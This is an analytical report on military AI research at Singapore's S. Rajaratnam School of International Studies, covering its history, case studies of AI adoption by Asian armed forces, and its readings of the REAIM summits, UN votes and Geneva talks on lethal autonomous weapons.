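# The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies on military AI governance in Asia

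## The school, its military technology programme and the talks it follows

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. It teaches master's and doctoral students, and its researchers write on defence, diplomacy and security, mostly in the Asia-Pacific. A small group of them studies how Asian armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The group also follows the international talks on what militaries may do with AI, and takes a modest part in them by organising meetings where officials discuss the subject.

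### From IDSS to RSIS

The school began as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, inaugurated on 30 July 1996. According to RSIS's *Building the Foundations*, a short history on the school's website, Tan wanted policymakers to understand the region's political uncertainty after the Cold War and what it might mean for Singapore's defence. The country had few think tanks at the time, and most studied domestic matters. The first director, S. R. Nathan, who later became president of Singapore, insisted that all research be relevant to policy. In 1998 the institute launched a master's degree in strategic studies with a class of ten.

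RSIS opened on 1 January 2007 as an autonomous school within the university, named after Singapore's first foreign minister. IDSS continued within the school, keeping the security research while the school took over the teaching. At the launch a few weeks before the opening, Nathan (2006) called the institute the "main pillar" of the new school in *Speech by President S R Nathan at 10th Anniversary Celebration of IDSS*. RSIS's *About the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS)* describes it as now the oldest and largest of five research centres, with ten programmes on subjects from Indonesia to maritime security. The name IDSS therefore refers to the whole institution before 2007 and to one centre since then.

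Two other parts of the school work on AI. The Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) studies cyber threats, disinformation and foreign interference. It pays particular attention to how small states and non-Western regions experience them, according to RSIS's *A Review of 2025* (2026). The Future Issues and Technology cluster, a team in the office of the school's executive head, covers what RSIS calls emerging issues where science and technology intersect with national security.

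### The Military Transformations Programme

Most of the school's work on military AI comes from the Military Transformations Programme, which IDSS set up in 2003 to study how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* lists three priorities. The first is military innovation, where researchers study how AI, autonomous systems and quantum technologies may lead to new kinds of weapons, and what lasting advantage a force might gain from them, looking as far ahead as 2040. The second is military competition, where they compare the strengths and weaknesses of armed forces and examine how a technological lead affects regional stability. The third is governance and norms, which covers the rules that militaries apply to these technologies, including voluntary norms, arms control and international law.

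The programme's staff list has four names: Manoj Harjani, the coordinator; Tran Thi Bich, a research fellow; Mei Ching Liu, an associate research fellow; and Marine Ourahli, a senior analyst. Harjani came from the Future Issues and Technology cluster. Before that he was a civil servant at the Ministry of Trade and Industry and in a government foresight unit, according to ISIS Malaysia's notes for a talk it hosted, *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry* (2025). Michael Raska, the group's most prolific author on AI in armed forces, signed *How are Singapore’s Armed Forces Innovating?* (2019) as the programme's coordinator. The staff list omits him, but his RSIS profile page, *Dr Michael Raska*, lists him as an assistant professor in the programme. Richard Bitzinger ran the programme before Raska, from 2012 to 2018, according to *Richard A. Bitzinger*, a biography from the Indian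 research organisation ORCA.

These numbers matter when weighing the programme's output, because three papers that agree may well all be by one person.

### From the revolution in military affairs to AI

When the programme started, defence analysts were arguing about a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), the idea that sensors, networks and precision weapons were changing war so deeply that a force without them would be outclassed. In *The SAF’s Next Challenge* (SAF stands for Singapore Armed Forces), Barry Desker (2004), then the director of IDSS, dated the belief to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War. In *U.S. Military Transformation and Implications for Asian Security*, Loo (2005) treated the United States as the main promoter of the idea and the change as unfinished.

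*The Economics of Singapore's RMA* (2004), an RSIS paper, described the revolution in military affairs (RMA) as central to the plan to turn Singapore's forces into a "third generation" military. IDSS writers therefore faced a problem their American colleagues did not, which was how much a small state should copy from a doctrine built around a superpower's needs. Bernard Loo edited a book on this problem, *Military Transformation and Strategy*. Its publisher, Routledge, criticises the literature for centring on America and says the book offers smaller powers a framework of their own.

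Bitzinger, who became a senior fellow in 2006, six years before he took over the programme, wrote about arms manufacturers. *The Defence Industry in the Post-Transformational World* (Bitzinger, 2008) considered the implications for the United States and Singapore. ORF, another Indian think tank, lists his later books on Asian arms industries and on emerging technologies in its biography, *Richard A. Bitzinger*. Raska's books moved in the same direction. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague where he is also a fellow, lists books on military innovation in small states (2016) and the "fourth industrial revolution" (2022), followed by *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), which he edited with Bitzinger.

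A short piece by Bitzinger (2021), in *4IR*, connects the older debate about revolutions in military affairs to the newer one about AI. He conceded that past revolutions had tended to promise too much and deliver too little, but argued that a new one, driven by AI and related technologies, might deliver. His argument is a forecast, and the record he cites is a reason to treat it with caution.

Since 2023 the programme's researchers have also published regularly on rules for military AI. RSIS lists papers by Harjani, Liu and their former colleague Wichuta Teeratanabodee on an international summit, on talks between China and the United States, and on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. These papers are about what states will agree to limit, whereas the earlier RMA literature was mostly about how to gain a military advantage.

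### The REAIM summits and the Geneva expert group

Most of that writing is about two diplomatic processes. One is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summits took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ministers and officials attend alongside military officers, companies, academics and campaign groups, but only governments can endorse the outcome document that each summit produces. The document can address any military use of AI, from maintenance schedules and intelligence analysis to the choice of targets. No state holds a veto, since a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it.

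The Netherlands also set up an expert body alongside the summits, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which published its final report in September 2025. Raska, who analyses the process, has also advised it as a member of the commission's expert advisory group.

The second process is narrower and more formal. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Roughly, these are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition. The group works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Diplomats, lawyers and military advisers represent those states. UN bodies, the Red Cross and campaign groups may attend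 and speak but do not take part in decisions.

The experts draft and recommend, but a conference of the states parties decides. That conference could add a protocol on autonomous weapons to the convention, as it did in 1995 for lasers designed to blind, and each state would then choose whether to accept it. Both bodies work by consensus, so in practice a single determined government can block a text.

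The outcome of the convention's review conference of 16–20 November 2026 depended on this rule. Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the conference was to consider what could form the basis of a future instrument on LAWS. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On the Saturday morning, after the scheduled end, the states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

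So much effort goes into one verb because a treaty and a voluntary text have different legal effects. A treaty binds every state that consents to it, usually by ratification, which often requires a vote in parliament and changes to national law. If a state breaks the treaty, the other parties can hold it legally responsible. Endorsing a REAIM document creates no legal duty. A government can do it quickly, and its successor can ignore the text without breaking the law.

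That weakness is also why such texts get written. States that will not accept legal limits on a technology they are still developing may accept a statement of good practice, and may later incorporate it into training, purchasing rules or even a treaty. A list of endorsements does not show whether this has happened, because a government can endorse a text and change nothing.

International humanitarian law applies to the use of autonomous weapons, even though no treaty deals specifically with them. It governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack, whatever weapon the force uses. The dispute in Geneva is over whether that law needs new rules for machines that select targets, and whether those rules should be binding.

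### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials acting for their governments, such as those in the expert group in Geneva. Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, usually on the understanding that nothing said commits a government. Track II talks are between people who do not speak for any state.

RSIS works mainly in the second and third of these settings. In November 2025 the Military Transformations Programme held a Track 1.5 conference on arms control and disruptive technologies. RSIS also records a workshop that year for regional officials on confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust. The school is the secretariat of the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), a Track II forum for defence institutes from the Association of Southeast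 Asian Nations. NADI sends recommendations to the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM). In September 2025 a research centre of the Thai armed forces organised a NADI meeting on AI in defence and how the ministers might cooperate on it.

In Southeast Asia, "Track II" means that speakers' words do not commit a government, but the speakers may still work for one. The Malaysian and Bruneian institutes that hosted NADI meetings in 2025 both belong to their countries' defence ministries, and officials attend other Track II forums "in their private capacities". A recommendation from such a forum may therefore reflect official thinking more closely than the name suggests.

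### What the school publishes

Much of the programme's writing on AI governance appears as IDSS Papers, and some as RSIS Commentaries. Both run to roughly 1,000 to 1,500 words, and RSIS lists them together under the heading "Commentaries". In a notice reprinted with *Defending Singapore Against Foreign Interference* (2019), RSIS described the Commentary series as a platform for timely and, where appropriate, policy-relevant analysis. A typical recent one, *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), opens with a synopsis of a few sentences, then goes straight into its argument. An in-house editor handles such pieces, without outside referees. They are useful as a record of what an informed observer thought in a given week, but they rarely have room to set out a method or test a claim against rival explanations.

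Working papers are much longer, often the length of a journal article, so an author has room to show the evidence. The notice on Bitzinger's 2008 paper describes the series as preliminary work meant to draw comment. Policy reports are also long but focus more on recommendations.

Event reports, by contrast, summarise what others said, and their length varies with the meeting. *25th APPSMO Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior Military Officers* (Rajeev, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2025) includes a notice that rapporteurs and an editor from RSIS interpreted the proceedings and that the participants neither reviewed nor approved the result. Such a report is good evidence of which subjects came up, but the lack of review makes it weaker evidence of what any delegation believes.

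The school's work gets its most thorough review from outside, when its researchers publish articles in academic journals or books and chapters with publishers such as Routledge, Springer and Oxford University Press. Journal referees normally see a full manuscript, while a book publisher may send out only a proposal and sample chapters, and editors of a collection often judge the individual chapters themselves. These works take a year or more to appear, and both the technology and the talks keep changing in the meantime.

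RSIS commentaries carry a standard notice that the views are the authors' own and not the school's official position. A claim in an IDSS Paper is therefore Harjani's or Liu's, and attributing it to RSIS is nearly always wrong. The notice is weaker evidence of independence from the government, because an author can write in a personal capacity and still depend on the government for access or money.

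These publications draw their evidence on military AI from case studies of how armed forces and other users adopt the technology, readings of diplomatic texts and votes, and consultations with officials.

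## Case studies of AI in Asian armed forces and in disinformation

The Military Transformations Programme's main comparison of countries is *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (Raska and Bitzinger, 2023), a collection of ten chapters by specialists. Three chapters deal with general questions, and the other seven cover the United States, China, Russia (two chapters), Europe, Australia, and Japan and South Korea together. In their introduction, Raska and Bitzinger ask how armies are fitting AI into their modernisation plans, what strategic effect it will have, and what influences whether a force adopts it.

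Those questions form a loose framework, and the chapters focus on different subjects. The American chapter covers governance, while one of the two Russian chapters covers the national AI strategy and the other covers military projects. These differences make it hard to rank the countries on a single scale.

Devitt and Copeland (2021) reviewed defence policy papers, ethics frameworks and opinion surveys for the Australian chapter, available as a preprint titled *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*. They found that Australia was committed to checking every new weapon against international law, but that its defence organisation had no governance framework for AI. It did have a technical report by government defence scientists that set out a method for managing ethical and legal risks, and they recommend building such checks into how Australia buys military AI. Devitt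 was the method's lead author, so the chapter is partly an insider's account.

### Who leads and what slows adoption

In *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a chapter for a December 2021 symposium at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Raska named the United States, China and "to a lesser degree Russia" as the powers driving the competition in military AI. He thought the American lead was narrowing because, for the first time in decades, the United States faced a rival that could carry out its own AI revolution. Smaller states such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel could still develop niche technologies, since much of the innovation now comes from commercial firms instead of large arms manufacturers.

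Most of the obstacles Raska lists are organisational. A force has to link sensors, networks and weapons across its army, navy and air force in real time, which many still cannot do. Commanders also need reasons to trust the software, which an enemy can mislead with false data. Raska concludes that steady funding, expertise and institutional agility will matter more than the inventions themselves. Like Bitzinger, he notes that earlier plans for "disruptive" change nearly always exceeded what budgets and technology allowed. He does not measure any particular force's progress with AI.

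A June 2022 paper (RSIS, 2022) found that China, Japan and South Korea had all joined the race for military AI but had made only limited efforts to ensure its responsible use.

### Japan and South Korea since 2023

The book's country assessments are more than three years old, and South Korea has probably moved furthest from the position described there. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) describes a rapid shift from policy discussion to active use. *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) reports the view of Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, at an RSIS workshop in February 2026. He thought South Korea had outpaced Japan, although both face shrinking populations and similar threats. South Korea makes military decisions more centrally than Japan, tests systems in demonstration units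 before introducing them across the force, and sets more concrete targets for personnel and capabilities.

At the workshop, Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University asked whether South Koreans have more confidence in AI, and Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University asked whether memories of Japanese militarism hold Japan back. Waidelich accepted both cultural factors as partial explanations. The RSIS discussant, Daniel Balazs, said the paper was pursuing too many questions at once, so its findings are best read as work in progress.

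Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, who wrote the 2023 chapter on the two countries, returned to Japan's case in March 2026 with *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*. He calls AI an essential enabler of readiness but warns against letting it drive defence planning. He argues that buying the technology without reforming structures, procedures and infrastructure could leave a dangerous disconnect in the force's capabilities. Raska made a similar point about organisation in 2021.

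### Raska's work on Singapore

The 2023 book has no chapter on Singapore or any other Southeast Asian state. *Reimagining Defense Innovation* (Raska, 2024) covers Singapore in another collection, *The Very Long Game*, whose 25 country studies share an outline, which makes them easier to compare. A review by the Australian Army Research Centre lists several patterns across the volume, including a narrow focus on machine learning and a lack of funded programmes for turning AI applications into military capability. It also found barriers to bringing AI into national industry under every kind of political system.

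Raska also planned a book of his own on the region. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Asian Armies* records a S$61,812 grant, from a 2021 funding call, for comparative case studies of East Asian militaries. The project aimed to help Singapore's defence policymakers notice new approaches to combat and to start a debate about whether established strategic ideas still hold. His RSIS profile lists no book under that title, but includes a 2024 journal article on how AI will change warfare in East Asia.

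His advice to the Singapore Armed Forces is more specific than his comparative work. In August 2025 RSIS republished a newspaper article in which he welcomed the decision to teach every recruit to operate drones but argued that this would not be enough. Ukraine's best drone units alter their equipment and tactics daily, while Russia relies more on mass production. Singapore has neither Ukraine's wartime habit of improvisation nor Russia's industrial scale. He proposed "innovation battalions" in which engineers and software developers work beside combat troops, under leaders willing to let experiments fail. His Ukrainian examples come from units fighting for survival, and he offers no case of a peacetime conscript force that has copied them.

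Rahmat (2025), in *DSTA to ramp up robotics, AI, cyber capabilities amid shifting threat landscape*, reports that Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which develops and buys technology for the armed forces, will concentrate more on drones, autonomy and AI. The agency and the national defence laboratories also planned to train language models with the French company Mistral AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*.

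### The "Super-OODA loop"

Much military interest in AI comes from a belief that the faster side wins. In August 2026 the deputy chief of India's air staff, Tejpal Singh, told a seminar that success would depend on shortening the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), according to The Week's *What is OODA loop and why is shortening it crucial* (2026). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed the idea in the 1970s from his experience of fighter combat. A pilot who completes the four stages faster than his opponent forces the opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. Boyd came to see orientation, working out what the observations mean, as the most important stage.

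Raska (2025), in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?*, argued in January that AI already speeds up every stage of the OODA loop and that within two decades it would run the whole loop in some situations. For example, systems intercepting hypersonic missiles would follow preset protocols and bypass the usual human oversight. He cited Ukraine as evidence that the change has begun, saying that AI there goes through drone footage in seconds that would take people hours. The commentary gives no source for that comparison.

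Three months later, Raska (2025) was more careful in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, a note funded by the British government for the Global Commission on REAIM. He concedes that the concept "remains largely academic and theoretical" and explains that "super" refers to a different kind of decision cycle, not a better one. Most of the note traces how the loop has changed since the Korean War and how it may change next. A shorter part covers the risks, mainly those that arise when software takes over orientation.

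In a hypothetical air-defence case, a radar picks up an object 40 kilometres from a port, flying towards it at 250 metres a second. The object will arrive in 160 seconds, and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it, which leaves 120 seconds for a decision.

- **Observe.** Software merges the radar track with data from drones and satellites.
- **Orient.** It compares the track with known flight patterns and labels the object a cruise missile, having ruled out an airliner that has lost its way.
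- **Decide.** It picks the best-placed battery and recommends firing.
- **Act.** The battery launches, either on an officer's order or under a rule set beforehand.

If a human crew needs 100 seconds for the first three stages and the software needs seven, the commander gains 93 seconds, which the crew could use to call air traffic control. Whether they do depends on the force's procedures and training, since the software does not require them to fire early.

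If the missile flies at two kilometres a second and the radar first detects it 140 kilometres away, it will arrive in 70 seconds. The interceptor needs 40 of those, which leaves 30, too few for the human crew. The software finishes with 23 seconds left, which is long enough for an officer to press a stop button but hardly long enough to find out why the software chose its label. If the system fires under preset rules, people last exercised real judgement when they wrote those rules.

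Human review can also disappear earlier, at the orientation stage. An officer who approves the launch may see only the words "cruise missile" and never learn which other explanations the software rejected. Raska calls the wider problem a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret the same event and people can no longer check their sources or logic in time. An anonymous expert he interviewed in Singapore in 2023 described a related problem. Forces point their sensors at whatever earlier analysis identified as important, so they may keep confirming what they already believe.

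Raska proposes four safeguards. Military colleges should teach officers to question the software's output. Somebody should be accountable at every stage, and commanders must be able to override a recommendation. Designers should test systems against false data and other attacks. International norms should cover the command and surveillance networks behind a weapon as well as the weapon itself. The first two safeguards help most when there is time to use them, as with the slower missile. With the faster one, the people to question are those who set the rules for automatic fire. Raska cites no trial of any of the four safeguards, so their value under combat pressure is unknown.

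### Warnings that arrive before anyone understands them

A reliable machine with a responsible officer in charge could still make a crisis worse, according to *AI and Military Decision-Making* (Phua, 2026), a commentary that RSIS published in June 2026. Dennis Phua was about to start a master's degree in strategic studies at the school and was not on its research staff. The commentary separates warning from interpretation. Sensors and software can detect unusual activity within seconds, but leaders still have to judge what the other side intends, and AI speeds that up much less.

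His example is Joint Sword-2024A, the Chinese exercise around Taiwan in May 2024. Governments could quickly see the ships and aircraft, but they could not be sure whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing for war. A cautious government might raise its readiness while it worked that out, and Beijing might then read the precaution as preparation to fight. The situation would then have become more dangerous even though both sides had acted sensibly.

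This exposes a gap in Raska's safeguards, which mainly protect against bad data, opaque software and missing accountability. The problem Phua describes remains even if the warning is accurate. He suggests asking four questions before acting on a warning: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. These questions are useful when deciding whether to move ships or put aircraft on alert, but they are little help to the crew facing a missile, since a launch is visible and irreversible and people may die if the crew waits.

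Phua's evidence is historical, and he is open about its limits. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated a possible missile attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to assess a Norwegian rocket launch. The warning alone did not determine the response in either case. The episodes support his point that time for reassessment is valuable, but he has no case in which AI has taken that time away.

### What the China workshop heard

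China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war that uses AI throughout weapons, command and decision-making. The IDSS China Programme discussed the subject at the workshop of 24 February 2026 where Waidelich spoke. Of the eight presenters, only Yang Zi worked at RSIS, so most of the analysis comes from outside scholars whom the school brought together. Seow wrote the report as rapporteur.

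On doctrine, Yang said that the PLA thinks in terms of "systems-of-systems confrontation". It wants to join its services into one network that gathers intelligence and reaches decisions faster than the enemy's, and it treats control of the electromagnetic spectrum as essential to this. He also said that Chinese observers of the war in Ukraine were unimpressed by Russia's outdated command structures and poor coordination, but impressed by cheap drones that destroyed expensive equipment. Yang expects China to respond by teaming crewed and uncrewed systems, strengthening electronic warfare and using AI in logistics.

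Qiao-Franco traced China's gradual, state-supported rise in AI from defence research in the 1950s to the current goal of global leadership by 2030. Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute described a less orderly process, in which the defence ministry resists strong regulation, the science ministry wants room for innovation and the foreign ministry wants China to look responsible. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong stressed fear of falling behind as a motive for the programme, citing a 2014 American plan for keeping a technological lead and the 2016 victory of the program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

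The obstacles discussed were mostly human. Wilder said that Chinese intelligence agencies share little with one another and that information often goes straight to Xi Jinping, which creates bottlenecks. He worried that favoring political loyalty over competence would discourage officers from thinking critically. James Char of RSIS pointed to the purges since 2015 and asked what the removal of two top generals in January 2026 would mean for military AI. He also wanted more attention paid to whether ordinary personnel know how to use the technology.

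Char and Wilder differed over past failures of Chinese military intelligence. Wilder had listed several events it had missed or misunderstood, including Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Char suggested that some of these failures might have come from agencies withholding information rather than from poor analysis. This matters for AI because software can help analysts sort through reports but cannot make a rival agency share them.

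Workshop participants also disagreed about stability and did not resolve the question. Mae Chow and Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argued that China's progress makes Beijing more confident and the United States and its allies feel more threatened. Balazs asked them to take seriously the Chinese argument that military AI stabilizes the region by preventing American dominance.

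### Working from open sources

Nobody on the workshop's participant list came from the PLA or a mainland Chinese institution. Outside researchers work from doctrine, speeches, reorganisations and announced exercises, which can show a force's aims and organisation. Yang could report that the PLA has trained with drone swarms and name missions they might serve, but an outsider cannot tell from this how well a swarm would work under jamming, or how often its software would act without an operator.

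Secrecy is a problem with friendlier governments too. Majumdar, in *Smart forces*, notes that neither Japan nor South Korea has said how much it intends to invest in defence AI, so nobody can compare their efforts by spending. Raska's policy note describes a Singaporean command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options, based on a 2021 fact sheet from the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF). The fact sheet is good evidence that the system exists and that the ministry wants people to know about it, but poor evidence of how well it works. Raska has taught and done research for the ministry and every branch of the armed forces, which may give him a better sense of what is plausible, but readers cannot check anything he learned in private.

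### Disinformation

Within RSIS, CENS is the main centre for research on disinformation, but researchers who study armed forces often encounter it too. Wilder told the February workshop that AI-generated deepfakes could become a tool for Chinese information operations. According to Zhang, China's internet regulator favours tighter rules because it fears deepfakes could undermine stability at home. Zeng added that the release of ChatGPT made officials worry about the Communist Party's ideological control. Beijing therefore sees the same technology as both a weapon and a threat, which may help explain why its ministries disagree about regulation.

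Raska reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, MINDEF and the Digital and Intelligence Service (the newest branch of the armed forces) use AI to scan networks for disinformation, malware and hostile influence campaigns. He gives no error rates, which matter here because a false alarm could mean treating a citizen's honest opinion as a foreign operation.

In the April 2025 note, Raska calls for international norms for military decision systems and protection against "cognitive attacks". Yet in the August article that RSIS republished, he urges the Digital and Intelligence Service to design deception operations and "cognitive overload attacks" that would disrupt an enemy's decisions before fighting starts. A small state may well want both, but a government that builds such tools has a reason to resist any rule against using them. Raska does not say which uses he would allow.

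## Readings of summit texts, votes and treaty talks

Governments rarely explain in public why they accept or refuse a rule on military AI. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu therefore study what governments endorse, how they vote and what their delegates argue. They compare each summit text with earlier ones and count the endorsements. Because the Military Transformations Programme attends the Geneva talks as an observer, they can also report arguments they heard themselves. Anyone can check the texts and the counts, but the explanations of why governments acted are less certain, because Harjani and Liu have to infer a government's motives unless its delegation explained its vote.

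### The three REAIM texts

The REAIM summits produced a "Call to Action" in 2023, a "Blueprint for Action" in 2024 and "Pathways to Action" in 2026. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game*, Harjani (2025) described the Call to Action as a broad appeal for more dialogue and the Blueprint as a step forward. He picked out the Blueprint's points on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews of military AI, and the governance of military data.

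Such a text is hard to carry out, as legal reviews of weapons show. An addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Harjani notes that few countries have the capacity to do this, and that AI is harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology. The same software might sort maintenance records in one unit and rank targets in another. The Blueprint offered no guidance on implementation, and no country committed money to it.

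Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, counted 40 endorsements of Pathways to Action three weeks after the summit. By July there were 45, according to Harjani (2026) in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*.

| Text | States endorsing, by date of count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | More than 50 (February 2026); nearly 60 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes |
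| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | More than 60 (January 2025); around 60 (July 2026) | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | 40 (26 February 2026); 45 (6 July 2026) | No | No |

Governments can sign after a summit ends, so the number of signatories depends on the date of the count. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), a comment from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, gives an even lower figure of 35. Eighty-five states attended in A Coruña, so if every signatory attended, the share that had signed rose from under half in February to just over half in July. Late signatures do not explain the drop from the previous summit, though, because the Blueprint had more than 60 signatories within about four months, while Pathways to Action had 45 after five.

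In Southeast Asia, only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025. Singapore had also endorsed the Call to Action. Harjani and Liu's 2026 papers give no regional breakdown for Pathways to Action.

They attribute the decline to lost momentum, as the summit took place several months late and relations had meanwhile deteriorated between China and the United States, and between the United States and Europe. They reject the suggestion that UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI drew states away from REAIM, since the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions too. That is good evidence of what the sponsors wanted, but a foreign ministry with few staff could still decide that one process was enough. Ariga thinks states feared accepting limits that their rivals would not, and that some were unsure about the future of their relations with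 Washington or Beijing. Neither account quotes a government giving any of these reasons.

### The Global Commission's advice

Harjani and Liu also compared Pathways to Action with the final report of the Global Commission on REAIM. Pathways to Action broadly includes the report's three guiding principles: international law applies, militaries should design and test AI systematically throughout its life, and the people who use it should be able to exercise informed judgement. It includes only two of the report's five core recommendations.

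| Core recommendation | In Pathways to Action? | Where it appears, or Harjani and Liu's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes | Paragraphs 8 to 10 |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Yes | Paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21 |
| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons | No | Nuclear-armed states want no conditions on their arsenals |
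| Set up a permanent dialogue mechanism | No | States are wary of the cost of sustaining new bodies |
| Develop a central expert network to spread knowledge and build capacity | No | The same concern about cost |

A government can carry out the two accepted recommendations alone, whereas the other three need a new treaty or institution. HCSS, which runs the commission's secretariat, is more positive, and its account of the summit cites the reference to the report in Pathways to Action as proof of the commission's direct contribution. But states might well have affirmed international law and human responsibility without the commission's advice, so even the two accepted recommendations are weak evidence of its influence. Harjani and Liu do not mention that their colleague Raska sits on the commission's expert advisory group, but their verdict on the commission is unflattering.

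Their explanation for the nuclear omission is incomplete. By Harjani's own account, the 2024 Blueprint, which the United States endorsed, called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Reluctance among nuclear powers may explain why states avoided a binding agreement, but not why they dropped a non-binding principle that at least one of those powers had accepted 17 months earlier.

### AI in nuclear command

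Harjani and Liu support their explanation with the vote on General Assembly resolution 80/23, which concerns AI in the systems that commanders use to monitor threats, plan nuclear operations and transmit orders. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, calls for human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that principle.

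Mennesson and Harjani (2026) warn in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that developers have little data with which to train or test AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. They add that an adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and that officers under pressure may trust its recommendations too readily because they look more objective than a colleague's opinion.

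No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage their systems.

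Mennesson and Harjani infer that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This is plausible, but the vote is little evidence of whether these governments would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should make that decision, yet a year later, under a new American president, the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained.

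### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Liu followed the debate in Geneva over a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair of the expert group introduced in July 2024 and revised after each round of talks. It listed elements that states might later put into a treaty or a voluntary document. The May 2025 version described a LAWS as a system that "can select and engage a target, without intervention by a human user".

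States disagreed first over the word "lethal". Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported that by September 2025 opponents of the word seemed ready to accept it, probably because a new proposal defined lethality to include injuries and damage to objects. Liu and Harjani (2026), in a paper with the same title, found that six months later supporters of the word wanted it to cover only effects on people, which put the compromise at risk. Under that definition, a weapon that attacked only empty bridges might fall outside the rules, although international humanitarian law protects civilian property as well as civilian lives.

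The talks made more progress on "identification". In September 2025 states could not agree whether to add it to selection and engagement, or whether a weapon would have to perform all three functions to meet the definition. Suppose an officer confirms that a group of vehicles are enemy tanks, and a drone then chooses which one to strike and when. The drone could fall outside a definition that requires all three functions. By March 2026 states were moving towards including identification but still disagreed on the wording.

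Delegations also disagreed about "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some objected that the phrase was ambiguous and had no basis in existing law. Others replied that the group should be willing to develop the law.

The same disagreement underlies the choice between a partial and a full ban. Harjani explained in *Military AI Governance in 2024* (RSIS, January 2025) that some states would ban only LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, while others want to ban them all. A partial ban would add less to the law, which already forbids attacks with weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whereas a full ban would also cover weapons that could reliably tell them apart. Neither camp can outvote the other under the consensus rule.

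Liu and Harjani attributed the deadlock in March 2026 to geopolitical tension and the interests of arms manufacturers. They saw an "obvious dividing line" between states that earn a lot from exporting weapons and states that only buy them, but named no state on either side. Accounts of the November review conference partly support their claim. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays diplomats' accounts that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. But Japan exported almost no weapons for decades, while France, one of the world's largest exporters, proposed a document with some binding parts. Alliances and threats probably influence states'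 positions at least as much as arms sales do.

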